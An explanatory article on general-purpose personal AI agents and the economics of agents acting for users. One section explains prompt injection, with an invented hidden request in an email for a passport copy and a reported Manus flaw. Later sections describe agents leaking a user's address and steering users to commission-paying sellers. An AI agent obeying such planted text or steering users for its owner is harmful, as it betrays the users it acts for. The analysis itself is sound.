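# General-purpose personal AI agents as intermediaries between users and services

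## What a general-purpose personal agent is and how it differs from a narrow assistant

A general-purpose personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person across many unrelated services, often without a new instruction for each step. It reads that person's email and calendar, signs in to their accounts, and can send messages, book travel or pay for things. It combines a large language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots such as ChatGPT, with software that turns the model's output into actions on a computer. Using an agent involves delegation, which means giving it a task and the authority to carry it out. For example, an agent with the right permission can send a message to a hotel instead of just drafting it as a chatbot would.

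A narrow assistant is an AI system limited to one service or one kind of task, such as a shop's shopping assistant, an airline's rebooking chat or the assistant inside a calendar program. It may run on the same language model as a general-purpose agent and do its one job just as well.

An agent's scope is a matter of degree. Someone who links a single Google Drive account to ChatGPT to find files has an assistant that does little more than search. The same person can link mail, calendar and shops and leave the system working overnight, so the permissions a user has granted are a better guide to an agent's scope than the product's name. Companies also sell wide and narrow versions. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list both Duet, an app in which the company's model Claude works as a proactive agent, and Personal Finance, a feature that covers only a person's linked bank, card, loan and investment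 accounts.

### A cancelled flight, handled two ways

Meta's *Introducing Muse* says the company's agent, Muse, can book travel, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among the tasks OpenAI promises for its own agent, Dots. The case below is invented, but it relies on functions that these companies describe.

A traveller has an evening flight from Chicago to Boston, a hotel room for that night and a meeting at ten the next morning. At three in the afternoon the airline cancels the flight and sends an email.

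The agent has permission to read the inbox and can start work before the traveller notices the message. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that, since 29 September 2026, a change in some of the services a user has linked to ChatGPT can start a task automatically. The agent takes the flight number, the booking reference and the deadline for free rebooking from the email.

Next it reads the calendar, where it finds the meeting in Boston and a video call at five that the traveller cannot take from a departure gate. It also checks its long-term memory, which holds notes from earlier conversations. The traveller once mentioned that they refuse connections shorter than an hour and that their employer reimburses fares up to $400.

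The agent then opens the airline's website in its own browser, signs in with a stored password and looks at the replacement flights. Afterwards it checks two other carriers and the train. It has not booked anything yet, but it has already entered the traveller's route and dates on sites the traveller has never visited.

The best option is a nine o'clock flight on another airline for $210, with a refund on the first ticket. The agent stops and sends an approval request, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the answers a user may be offered when ChatGPT wants to act in a linked app: refuse, allow this once, allow this and later low-risk actions on the same account, or, for some personal accounts, always allow. The traveller allows the purchase once. With Muse, the payment service Link can then issue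 a single-use card number, so the seller never receives the real one.

Muse lets a user grant permission to read mail without granting permission to send it. This traveller has granted both, so the agent finally drafts a note telling the hotel that the guest will arrive after midnight, asks for approval again, sends the note and corrects the calendar. The traveller has only had to answer two approval requests.

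The user's answer to such requests matters a great deal. *个人AI大发布时代来了，我们真的需要Muse吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr), retells a Guardian report about Matt Robb, a technology blogger who let Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings. Robb had chosen "always allow" but believed that Muse would still need his confirmation to accept an offer. Muse sent Robb's home address to a buyer, who turned up at the door.

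Suppose the traveller instead has three narrow assistants that same afternoon: one in the airline's app, one in the calendar program and one on the hotel's website. The traveller has to see the email first, then open the airline's app and ask for other flights. The app's assistant has no information about the meeting or the video call, and it offers three flights, all on that airline. The traveller asks the calendar's assistant which of the three arrival times fits, then goes back to the airline's app, picks a flight and pays. The traveller also has to type the booking number and new arrival time into the hotel's assistant. If the airline has nothing suitable, the traveller has to search again on another carrier's site, where the assistant has no record of the booking.

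Even if each of these assistants works perfectly, the traveller is still the only link between them and has to pass along the cancellation, the free hours, the price limit and the arrival time. This is tiring, and the traveller may forget to tell the hotel. It also means that the hotel has no access to the calendar, and that no single program has access to all three of the inbox, the airline account and the means of payment.

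### How an agent gets into a service

One way an agent can reach a service is through a connector, a link that lets it read from or act in the service through a programming interface, a set of commands that one program offers to another. Typically the user signs in once and agrees to a list of permissions, and the service issues a digital key that works only for those permissions. To learn about tomorrow's meetings, for example, the agent sends a short structured request and gets a structured answer without using a web page. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists finding a file, summarising a document and looking up a message as the simplest uses. Some apps also let ChatGPT take actions in the service.

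The actions a connector allows can change over time. Until July 2026, Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software, could only search and read. It can now also draft and send email, manage calendar events and update stored files, but its access to Teams, the chat program in the same package, remains read-only. An administrator has to consent before an organisation's members can use any of the new functions. Claude has the same link to the user's inbox as before, but a mistake can now reach people outside the organisation.

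An agent can also use a service through the same website that people use. It opens a page, receives a picture of the screen, works out where to click, clicks, and receives a new picture. OpenAI described this cycle in early 2025 for its Computer-Using Agent model, which clicked, scrolled and typed until it judged the task complete or needed the user. It paused for login details and for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. On WebArena, a benchmark that has agents carry out tasks on imitation websites, the model completed 58.1% of the tasks, compared with 78.2% for people. That early result is nearly two years old, so it is a poor guide to the agents now on sale.

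Many agents use both connectors and the graphical interface. According to eWeek's *Claude Can Now Click, Type, and Work Across Your Desktop*, Claude first tries a connector for services such as Slack or Google Calendar, and uses the mouse, keyboard and screen when it finds none. This order makes sense because a structured request is less error-prone than guessing which button on a page means "confirm".

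The two routes also differ in how much control the service has. A connector exists only where the service offers or permits one, and the service decides which data and actions to expose. An agent operating a browser needs no prior agreement, so it can try almost any website, though some websites try to keep agents out. The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler notes in *The AI Assistant Wars* (2026) that Amazon blocks other companies' agents.

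Agents store credentials because a browser is of limited use without a way to log in. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites through ChatGPT's own password manager or through 1Password, a commercial one. Meta keeps passwords in separate storage so that Muse can use them without seeing them. This protects the passwords, because a model cannot leak one it never received, but it does not by itself limit what the agent does after logging in. An agent signed in to a shop can do whatever the shop lets the account holder do, unless some other rule stops it.

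### Memory and acting unprompted

A language model keeps nothing between conversations, so long-term memory has to come from the software around it. This software usually writes short notes during a conversation, stores them, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input later. Anthropic moved Claude to a version of this design in July 2026, replacing a daily summary with separate entries by category. Since August, users have been able to read, edit and delete the entries, and topics such as health or beliefs stay out of memory unless the user turns them on. In Meta's dinner party example for Muse, the agent suggests a menu and, before sending the invitations, accounts for the guests' dietary restrictions, which the user had mentioned earlier.

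Memory matters more once an agent starts work by itself. It can start on a schedule, as when a user asks for a summary every Monday, or in response to an event, like the cancellation email above. Newer agents also look for work, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Drawing on the company's launch material, Reynar (2026) explains in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that a dot with no assigned task reads through the user's connected apps, using tools that cannot change anything, and looks for ways to help. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives another example, in which a television drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot checks the store's price-match policy and, with the user's approval, starts a refund request.

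These are the companies' own examples, chosen to sell a product, and they don't show how often an unprompted suggestion is useful. Siegler nevertheless considers such suggestions the real break with older assistants. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) argues that people who can ask for anything often ask for nothing, or try one idea and drift away, so an agent that makes suggestions first solves a problem that better answers alone would not. Siegler cautions that too many suggestions will annoy people, and that suggestions revealing how much the agent has read may unsettle them. None of this works until the user connects email and calendar, which requires considerable trust in a company that may have done little to earn it.

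### Prompt injection

Broad access exposes an agent to prompt injection, a security problem that ordinary software does not have in the same form. An attacker plants text in an email, web page or file, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

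A language model can mistake text in an email for an instruction because it receives the user's request, the developer's standing rules and the email's contents as one sequence of text. Developers mark the source of each part and train models to follow the request and treat the email only as information. This training makes mistakes rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

Suppose the traveller's inbox also holds a message disguised as a notice from the airline. It includes a request, in white text on a white background, to send a copy of the passenger's passport to a certain address so that rebooking can go ahead. A person would not see the request, but an agent would read it with the rest of the message, and sending a document to an airline would seem a plausible part of its task.

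A narrow assistant can fall for the same trick, but it has less access to the user's data and accounts. The chat assistant on a hotel's website holds no passport scans and cannot send mail from the guest's account. Kobie's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's warning that a successful attack on ChatGPT agent, the 2025 forerunner of Dots, can do more damage because the agent takes direct actions, including on sites where the user has logged in.

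In September 2026 the security group Salt Labs disclosed such a weakness in Manus, an agent platform. According to 爱范儿, an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, run code inside the victim's Manus workspace and reach the credentials for connected services. Four days later Manus launched Cue, a personal agent product that gives each agent its own email address, phone number and wallet so that it does not always have to act through the user's accounts.

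### From a 1994 proposal to the products of 2026

The idea of a personal agent long predates today's AI systems. In 1994 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, published *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, which described software that learns a person's habits by observing them at work. Maes and colleagues built prototypes that handled email, scheduled meetings and filtered news. The user set two confidence thresholds for an agent. It acted without asking when its confidence was above the higher threshold, and only made a suggestion when its confidence was between the two. Today's "allow once" and "always allow" menus also govern when an agent may act without asking, but the user now grants permission by type of action and does not see the agent's confidence.

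Apple bought Siri, a voice assistant, in 2010, but the product did not meet the hopes raised by the purchase. The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) calls the result "disappointingly moronic". Siri could set a timer or send a text, but it could not work through a problem that spanned several apps. Language models made this possible. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which had a virtual computer, could navigate websites and asked permission before consequential steps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes a system that carries out tasks on the user's instructions. Always-on agents came later.

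The first general-purpose personal agents came from outside the large companies. Peter Steinberger, an independent developer, started OpenClaw in late 2025 as an open-source project that runs on the user's own machine and takes messages through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. He joined OpenAI in February 2026. A start-up called Instinct followed with an agent that messaged its users from the outset to tell them what it could do for them. It probably appeared around the end of August, since Siegler mentions early enthusiasm for it on 1 September and The Economist, writing on 20 October, dates its release to the previous two months.

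Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. It was first available in the United States on iPhones, Android phones and the web, and people can also talk to it in WhatsApp. Most of its features are free, with subscriptions for heavier use. According to Siegler, it was still the top app in Apple's App Store six weeks later.

OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users give a dot goals and define what it may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). At first only adults on the more expensive plans could have one. The individual Pro plans started at $100 a month, and OpenAI excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.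 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the feature needed a great deal of computing power and that starting small would show how people used it. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and made it available in the three excluded markets. Plus subscribers in the United States also gained Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT once the user approves them.

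Anthropic opened Duet to Pro and Max subscribers on 21 October as a research preview, an early release for testing. Google's Gemini Spark was still in beta in mid-October, and Siegler found that it was attracting much less attention than Muse.

Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, is a borderline case of a general-purpose personal agent. Siegler rates it above the old Siri but below Muse or Dots, and 爱范儿 does not yet count it as an agent. But it comes installed on practically every Apple device, and Apple, like Google, already holds much of the mail and calendar data that Meta, OpenAI and Instinct must persuade people to share. Siegler thinks this gives Apple and Google an advantage that their current products do not reflect.

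If one agent handles most of a person's dealings with shops, banks and airlines, the company that runs it gains influence over both the user and those businesses. Because the agent needs access to the user's accounts to be useful, one planted instruction or one careless "always allow" permission can cause harm across every linked account. Someone who has built up years of preferences and routines with one agent may also find it hard to switch to another or manage without one.

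## The case for one agent that answers to the user

A company gains influence through an agent only if it controls the agent, so one response is to put the user in control. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) make the fullest argument for this in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They hold that an agent loyal to its user could save time and also let people deal with sellers, and with one another, without going through the companies that now stand between them.

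Those companies are platforms, such as Amazon in shopping, Google in search and Meta in online communication. Kapoor and colleagues compare them with human intermediaries such as lawyers, who represent one client, and matchmakers, who go back and forth between two parties. They describe today's platforms as go-betweens that work for themselves and set the terms on which the two sides meet. eBay, for example, stops buyers and sellers from exchanging contact details, which would let them trade elsewhere.

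A platform agent, an agent controlled by a company that profits from where it sends users, would continue this arrangement. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to build agent advocates instead. The user would control an agent advocate, and it would serve only that user's interests, as a lawyer serves a client. It could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see what it does and what data it collects. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to come first, because platforms already have the users, the data and billions invested in AI. They treat the two types as ends of a scale, so a real product can fall between them.

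Some of the examples concern network effects, which make a service valuable because other people already use it. An agent advocate could set up a group chat among friends who use different messaging apps, so that nobody has to join another app to reach the others. It could collect posts from several social networks and show them in one place without the advertising and tracking. It could also read an article, decide whether it is worth the price, and provably forget it if not, so that the publisher loses nothing. People who can meet only through a self-interested go-between depend on its goodwill, but the authors write that if each has a loyal representative, they "are not subject to the same arbitrary power".

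*Rise of the Knowmebots* (Whitt, 2025) traces the idea of a program that belongs to its user to a 1988 draft by Robert Kahn and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet. They described "Knowbots", programs that would move between databases to answer a user's queries and protect that user's sensitive material. Whitt distinguishes an agent's capability from its "agentiality", the degree to which it truly represents its user. A highly capable agent can still be what Whitt calls a double agent, one that claims to represent the user while covertly working for others. To prevent this, Whitt would place agents under duties of care and loyalty, like those the law imposes on trustees.

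*New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* (Reisman and Whitt, 2024) describes what such agents might do. One would decide which personal data to disclose, another would carry a shopper's identity and basket from site to site, and a third would negotiate prices. A customer could then ask a company to have its AI contact the customer's own.

### What it costs to look around

The economic argument starts with transaction costs, the costs of using a market beyond the price of the goods. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1937 that people also have to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps its word. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do much of this work for very little. They observe that large platforms such as Airbnb, LinkedIn and Zillow arose where people had trouble finding a suitable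 match. A platform charges for saving both sides that trouble. If an agent can do the same for the price of computing, the platform has less to charge for.

An invented example shows how this works. A customer is moving house, and forty firms would do the same job equally well. Their prices are spread evenly between $400 and $600. If the customer asks *n* of them for a quote, the lowest quote will on average be

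400 + 200 / (*n* + 1) dollars.

Getting each quote takes the customer 25 minutes of forms and phone calls, or $12.50 if the customer values an hour at $30. The agent uses five cents of computing per quote.

| Who searches | Quotes | Average lowest price | Cost of searching | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer | 3 | $450 | $37.50 | $487.50 |
| Customer | 40 | $405 | $500 | $905 |
| Agent | 40 | $405 | $2 | $407 |

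The customer is right to stop at three quotes, because a fourth would lower the expected price by $10 but take $12.50 worth of time. The agent makes the customer about $80 better off, with $45 from the lower price and the rest from saved time.

Suppose a comparison website shows all forty quotes on one page. Since the customer would otherwise spend $487.50, the website can add up to $82 in fees before the customer would do better searching alone. If the customer has an agent that can do the same search for $407 in total, the website can add at most $2. It may still earn money from reviews, guarantees or help when a move goes wrong, but it can no longer charge much for saving the customer's time.

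Shahidi and colleagues expect gains beyond easier comparison. Agents don't get tired or impatient, so they can hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. They could begin bargaining over a summer rental a year and a half ahead. They could also choose phone contracts that fit people's actual usage, which would cut the profits firms make from customers who misjudge it. Some searches that nobody bothers with today would become worth doing.

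### Where cheap searching causes trouble

The example assumes that the moving firms don't mind forty enquiries for every job. If every customer used an agent this way, each firm would answer more than thirteen times as many enquiries for the same number of moves. If a quote takes ten minutes of staff time, also at $30 an hour, quoting would cost the firms $200 per completed move, up from $15 when customers asked only three firms. The extra $185 is more than twice what the customer saved. Firms would have to recover it through higher prices, ignore some enquiries or automate their quotes as well.

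Shahidi and colleagues call this problem congestion and give hiring as an example. AI makes it easy to send a customised cover letter, so employers receive many more applications and find it harder to pick the right candidate. Each applicant acts sensibly, but together they make the market work worse. One remedy is to charge a fee for actions that have become too easy. Cloudflare, a company that manages internet traffic, already lets website owners charge automated visitors.

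Sellers may also respond by making prices harder to compare. A moving firm could quote a low price and add charges for stairs and packing later. Agents could disappoint as the internet did, which largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers even though many economists expected it to. Easier search can even raise prices when products differ, because buyers who find exactly what they want are less willing to switch. An agent that tells a seller a lot about its user's tastes may also reveal how much the user would pay.

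An agent also has to know what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues contrast selling a home, where price and speed matter most, with buying one, where the buyer may care about the commute, schools, layout and dozens of other things. The moving quotes were easy to rank because every firm in the example was equally good. It takes experiments to find out whether agents choose well among real sellers.

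Shahidi and colleagues reason from economic theory and leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. One of them, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, though they present the chapter's views as theirs alone.

### Why the agent has to be broad

A moving firm's own assistant can produce that firm's quote in seconds, but it cannot get the customer a quote from a competitor. Similarly, an assistant confined to one shop, however capable it is, cannot tell the user that another shop sells the same kettle for less.

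Shahidi and colleagues call an agent that comes with the platform a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes that a bowling alley lends its customers. They call one that the user takes from site to site a "bring-your-own" agent. A bowling-shoe agent needs almost no setup and has access to the platform's data and tools, but it may favour the platform's own offers or leave out everyone else's. A bring-your-own agent can compare platforms, but a platform may slow it down or give it worse access.

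An agent can compare sellers without access to all of a person's accounts and data. Shahidi and colleagues also describe user-controlled specialists, such as a travel agent that works across all competing booking sites. Such a specialist, though narrow, could deliver most of the savings in the moving example. The search-cost argument therefore supports an agent that covers many sellers more strongly than one that handles many kinds of tasks.

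The argument for an agent that spans both is that it has more information about the user. When the flight was cancelled, a specialist agent would not have had the traveller's calendar or spending limit. A general-purpose agent can use one store of preferences for every purchase. Kapoor and colleagues predict that separate agents for email, groceries and investments will eventually merge, from the user's point of view, into "a single digital concierge". Products such as Muse and Dots fit that prediction so far, although Kapoor and colleagues would place the companies behind both near the platform end of the scale.

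### What would have to change

Kapoor and colleagues don't expect agent advocates to succeed on their own. They want the public to have access to capable models and computing power that platforms do not own. A small company could build an advocate on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but would be vulnerable if the supplier changed its strategy. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce that risk. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want democracies to fund public AI development, and to make computing power affordable for as long as good agents need more of it than a home computer can provide.

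They also call for shared standards. Credentials would identify an agent and the person or company accountable for it, and common protocols would let agents from different makers communicate. Transactions would pass through independent clearinghouses, similar to today's payment networks, that would watch for fraud and collusion and give users some recourse.

Their last demand is that competition regulators stop platforms from shutting out agent advocates. Regulators could bar platforms from blocking agents' access to ordinary web pages, and perhaps require platforms to offer programming interfaces to authorised agents. Whether users already have a legal right to bring an agent to a website is a separate dispute.

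Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody has fully solved the technical problem of making an agent loyal. They also accept that a company that starts out with an advocate has the same profit motive as its rivals and may later turn it into a platform agent. They acknowledge that most people may prefer the convenience of a platform's product, and that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. But they argue that agents have an advantage those attempts lacked. A new social network is of little use until other people join, whereas an agent can work with the services people already use, so one small company can start without waiting for anyone else.

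That reply holds only if the services give the agent access. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on Shahidi and colleagues, shares the hope for consumer-controlled agents but doubts that they can succeed by clicking through websites built for people. Many businesses already restrict such agents because the agents threaten their business models. Rothschild expects the market to move towards agents that communicate directly with a business's agents and programming interfaces. Platforms could still protect themselves by restricting that communication, which would keep it hard for users to leave. The rest of the proposal therefore depends most on the demand for regulation.

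### OpenClaw as a working example

OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's open-source agent, shows that parts of this proposal can already work. According to FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, a component called the Gateway runs on the user's device, manages the links to services such as email and calendar, and stores the user's memories and preferences there.

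To book a restaurant, the Gateway might look up the user's free evenings and dietary preferences and send them with the request to a language model. The model works out what to do, but the Gateway keeps the connections and the memory. A user unhappy with Claude can switch to ChatGPT or DeepSeek with a one-line command. The calendar stays connected, and the new model receives the same notes about the user as the old one.

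The memories are ordinary text files that the user can open, correct or delete. According to ClawDocs' *Architecture Overview*, settings and passwords also stay on the user's disk, and the only cloud service the program depends on is the one that supplies the model. FitzGerald suggests rotating among model suppliers so that no single company builds up a complete record of the user. Each supplier would still receive whatever the Gateway sent it, so rotation would only split the record among several companies. To keep everything private, the user has to run the model at home too.

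Other companies have copied the general approach. FitzGerald lists versions from Xiaomi, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, as well as Nvidia's NemoClaw, which adds security tools and lets users choose the model. FitzGerald concludes that lock-in is a design choice and wants the leading companies to let users export their memories, chat histories and files in standard formats.

### Who can run it, and on whose models

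Setting up OpenClaw has taken some skill. NVIDIA's setup guide requires basic use of a terminal, the text window for typing commands, and strongly recommends a separate machine or an isolated system holding only the data the agent needs. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that a September update made installation simpler. Users are still responsible for security, however, because no central provider secures the whole system for them. Attackers have already used malicious add-ons and prompt injection against OpenClaw.

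Running the model at home is expensive. A May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Local models* recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers or equivalent graphics hardware, at about $30,000 or more, for comfortable use. A single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can handle only lighter requests, and more slowly. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* is more encouraging, recommending a 27-billion-parameter model for cards with at least 24 gigabytes and 9- or 12-billion-parameter models for cards with 12 to 16.

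Nvidia sells graphics cards, so it has an interest in the cheaper answer, but the two pages don't contradict each other. A model can run on a home computer and still be a poor choice for an agent that reads email from strangers. OpenClaw's developers warn that small or heavily compressed models are more vulnerable to prompt injection. When a local model struggles, they suggest a "lean mode" that removes the browser, the scheduler and the messaging tool. This may get the agent working again, but it loses the tools that let it act across services and without being prompted. They also advise people with a local model to keep a hosted one as a fallback.

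A user who takes that advice can choose from many model suppliers. OpenClaw's *Model providers*, in a version from July 2026, lists more than thirty, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Mistral and several Chinese companies. Some of them sell access to other companies' models. A user who has a dispute with one supplier can switch to another, an advantage they would not have with an agent tied to a single company.

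But several of the best-known suppliers also sell rival agents, and they decide how OpenClaw may use their models. Anthropic permits one route through its own command-line program. OpenClaw's developers describe one of their sign-in methods for Google as unofficial and warn that some users have reported restrictions on their Google accounts after using outside software. They advise anyone who tries the method to use an account that isn't critical. Someone whose email and calendar are on the same Google account could lose access to those as well as to the model. Kapoor and colleagues had warned about this dependence on suppliers a year earlier.

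OpenClaw no longer depends on its founder alone. *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026) announced support from Red Hat, a large open-source software company. In December, *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform* (Foroudian) still described a program that people run on their own infrastructure, with control over their data and memory. But companies with other aims can also use its design. Meta has acknowledged that OpenClaw heavily inspired Muse, although it says it built Muse from scratch (Begeek, *Meta ne le cache plus*, 2026). People who want something like OpenClaw without the setup can now get it from Meta, one of the platforms that Kapoor and colleagues hoped agents would help users bypass.

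## The case that one agent would concentrate power over users and services

An agent that saves people from dealing with dozens of platforms may become a platform itself. Critics argue that the owner of a popular general-purpose agent would become a gatekeeper, a company that services must go through to reach users. (Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, "gatekeeper" is also a legal status with duties.) The argument applies to agents that a company controls, such as Muse, and much less to a copy of OpenClaw on someone's own computer.

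### How the owner becomes a gatekeeper

When the agent rebooked the cancelled flight, the traveller never saw an airline's website. The original airline could not offer the traveller a better seat or its own credit card, and it lost the sale to a competitor. If most passengers booked this way, airlines would depend on agents to bring them customers.

People have begun to leave some of their browsing to AI. *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports that one in five shoppers started their shopping with AI during Cyber Week, the sales period around Black Friday. But agents still browse far more than they buy. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) cites October data from HUMAN Security, a company that monitors automated visits to websites, showing that about 85% of observed agent requests went to product and search pages.

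Shops earn advertising money when people browse. Azhar (2026) points out in *Your agent, whose interests?* that Amazon took $68 billion from advertising last year, mostly from sponsored listings. An agent doesn't scroll past those listings and buy on impulse, so Azhar sees an obvious reason for Amazon to block Muse. Meanwhile, Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, shops on other retailers' sites.

Once agents do the shopping, sellers have to compete for the agent's choice. A file of Muse's shopping instructions gives some idea of what that could involve. Profound, which sells software for tracking how agents treat brands, says it extracted the file in September, and *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contents. Muse's first instruction is to save the shopper money. But it should also fill the top five places with well-known merchants,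 drop products priced far outside the normal range, and by default check no more than three shops on the open web. Only products in Meta's own catalogue can be bought inside the chat.

The moving example assumed an agent that would ask forty firms for a quote. Muse also searches Meta's catalogue, which typically returned about 60 products from 30 merchants in Profound's small test. A shop outside both the catalogue and the three websites has no chance of a sale through Muse. Meta may have changed the file since September, but a new shop with unusually low prices would still have good reason to join the catalogue and make itself better known.

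Fourteen retail and travel companies, including Sainsbury's, Argos and easyJet, joined Muse's British launch in November, according to Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026). Meta, Shopify and Walmart are also developing the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for dealings between a customer's agent and a business's agent. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, expects uneven adoption because some businesses don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers. But a business that holds out while its competitors join may lose orders, and businesses will find it harder to refuse a fee as more orders come through the agent.

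Each task also gives the company that owns the agent information that could improve the next one. The agent remembers details from conversations, a purchase shows the price the user accepted and the options they turned down, and a failed order may help the company serve other customers of the same shop. Better service then attracts more users, who attract more sellers. Meta has made commitments about Muse users' data, but The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* stresses that Meta can revoke them.

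Defenders of agents can reply that Amazon and Google already have this kind of power, and that agents might weaken it. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) expect direct dealings between agents to undermine businesses that depend on people's attention. The critics' best answer is that a general-purpose agent covers more of a person's life. Amazon can influence what its customers buy on Amazon, but one agent may choose a user's shop, airline and insurer, and also read their mail.

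The agent also takes over a decision that search engines leave to the user, because it can pick from the results itself and then act. *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats agents as a new layer between people and services, following search engines, social media and "super apps". The review deliberately concentrates on risks, and most of its evidence comes from chatbots and AI search because agents that carry out tasks are so new.

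### How agents earn money

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told developers in September 2026 that Meta would "profit by taking a small fee from transactions" made through Muse, and he raised the subject again on the company's 21 October earnings call. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Meta plans to charge a business when Muse helps it complete a sale. Basic use will stay free.

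By that call, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse. A quarter of them used it daily, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Zuckerberg said Meta already earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its other apps and expects Muse to bring in more.

Dots and Duet come with paid plans instead, and OpenClaw's users pay for a model or the hardware to run one. Apple sells expensive devices, so Azhar thinks it has little need for referral fees from a travel site. A subscription does not guarantee that an agent will be loyal to its user, since the company can add commissions later, but a company that relies on subscriptions loses money when dissatisfied users cancel.

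In *Meta free-agent economics*, the consultant Neely (2026) expects Meta's approach to beat subscriptions, because a company that earns from sellers can always undercut one that charges users $20 a month. Neely also predicts sponsored recommendations and preferred merchants, which go beyond the fee Zuckerberg has announced.

### Steering at four dollars a purchase

Seller fees make it profitable for an agent's owner to steer users, which means directing them to one seller or service because it benefits the owner. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle with the same delivery and warranty. One charges $100 and pays the agent's owner nothing. The other charges $104 and pays the owner 8% of the price, or $8.32. The table compares a million purchases at each shop.

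| | Agent picks the $100 shop | Agent picks the $104 shop |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users pay | $100 million | $104 million |
| Agent's owner receives | $0 | $8.32 million |
| Chosen shop keeps | $100 million | $95.68 million |

Steering earns the owner $8.32 million and costs users $4 million. The remaining $4.32 million comes out of the more expensive shop's revenue. That shop keeps only $95.68 per kettle, but it still gains from the deal if supplying a kettle costs it less than that, because without the agent those customers would have gone to its competitor.

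The cheaper shop can try to win customers back by paying the agent's owner more than $8.32 per kettle. At its present price, this would leave the shop with less than $91.68, so it might well raise the price. The two shops would then compete over how much they pay the agent's owner, and a price cut would no longer be enough to attract customers.

Charging every shop the same percentage would reduce the problem but not remove it. If both shops paid 8%, the agent's owner would still earn an extra 32 cents from the more expensive kettle, or $320,000 over a million purchases. A flat fee for each order would remove that difference, but the owner would still have a reason to avoid shops that refuse to pay.

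Users are unlikely to notice any of this. A price of $104 looks normal to someone who never sees the $100 offer. At the $30 an hour used in the moving example, the $4 difference is worth eight minutes of the user's time. A user who spends longer than that checking the agent's choice loses more than they could save, and people use an agent to avoid that kind of checking.

An agent could show which shops it compared, what each charged and what commission each would pay the agent's owner, but the list might leave out the cheapest shop. The user could not tell whether the agent avoided that shop or just stopped looking. A second agent with a different owner might find the cheaper offer. Researchers could also send the same request thousands of times and test whether commissions predict the agent's choice, but they would need to know the commissions. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) finds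 that no rule or standard mechanism requires developers to disclose such conflicts of interest.

The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report by Sally Hubbard, raises the same worry about airline tickets. A passenger cannot tell whether the agent has found the best fare or a more expensive one that earns the agent's owner a commission. Hubbard adds that an agent may know more than the seller about how much the passenger would pay. The traveller's agent, for example, had a note that the employer reimburses fares up to $400. At an 8% commission, the agent's owner would earn $16.80 from the $210 flight the agent chose and $31.20 from a $390 one. The traveller might not object to the higher fare, since the employer would pay.

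Like Whitt, Hubbard wants the law to hold AI agents to the duties that human representatives owe their clients. Hubbard also recommends outside audits, limits on surveillance modeled on the data protections that business customers already get, and rules to stop dominant companies from using their infrastructure to exclude competitors. Hubbard thinks agents from new companies could help merchants, publishers and workers against today's platforms. But the argument rests on the owners' incentives, which alone cannot show how often agents steer users.

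### Where users kept control of earlier software

People have relied on software to act for them before, and have sometimes lost control of it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare spam filters, ad blockers, recommender systems that choose videos or products, and robo-advisors, which manage investments automatically.

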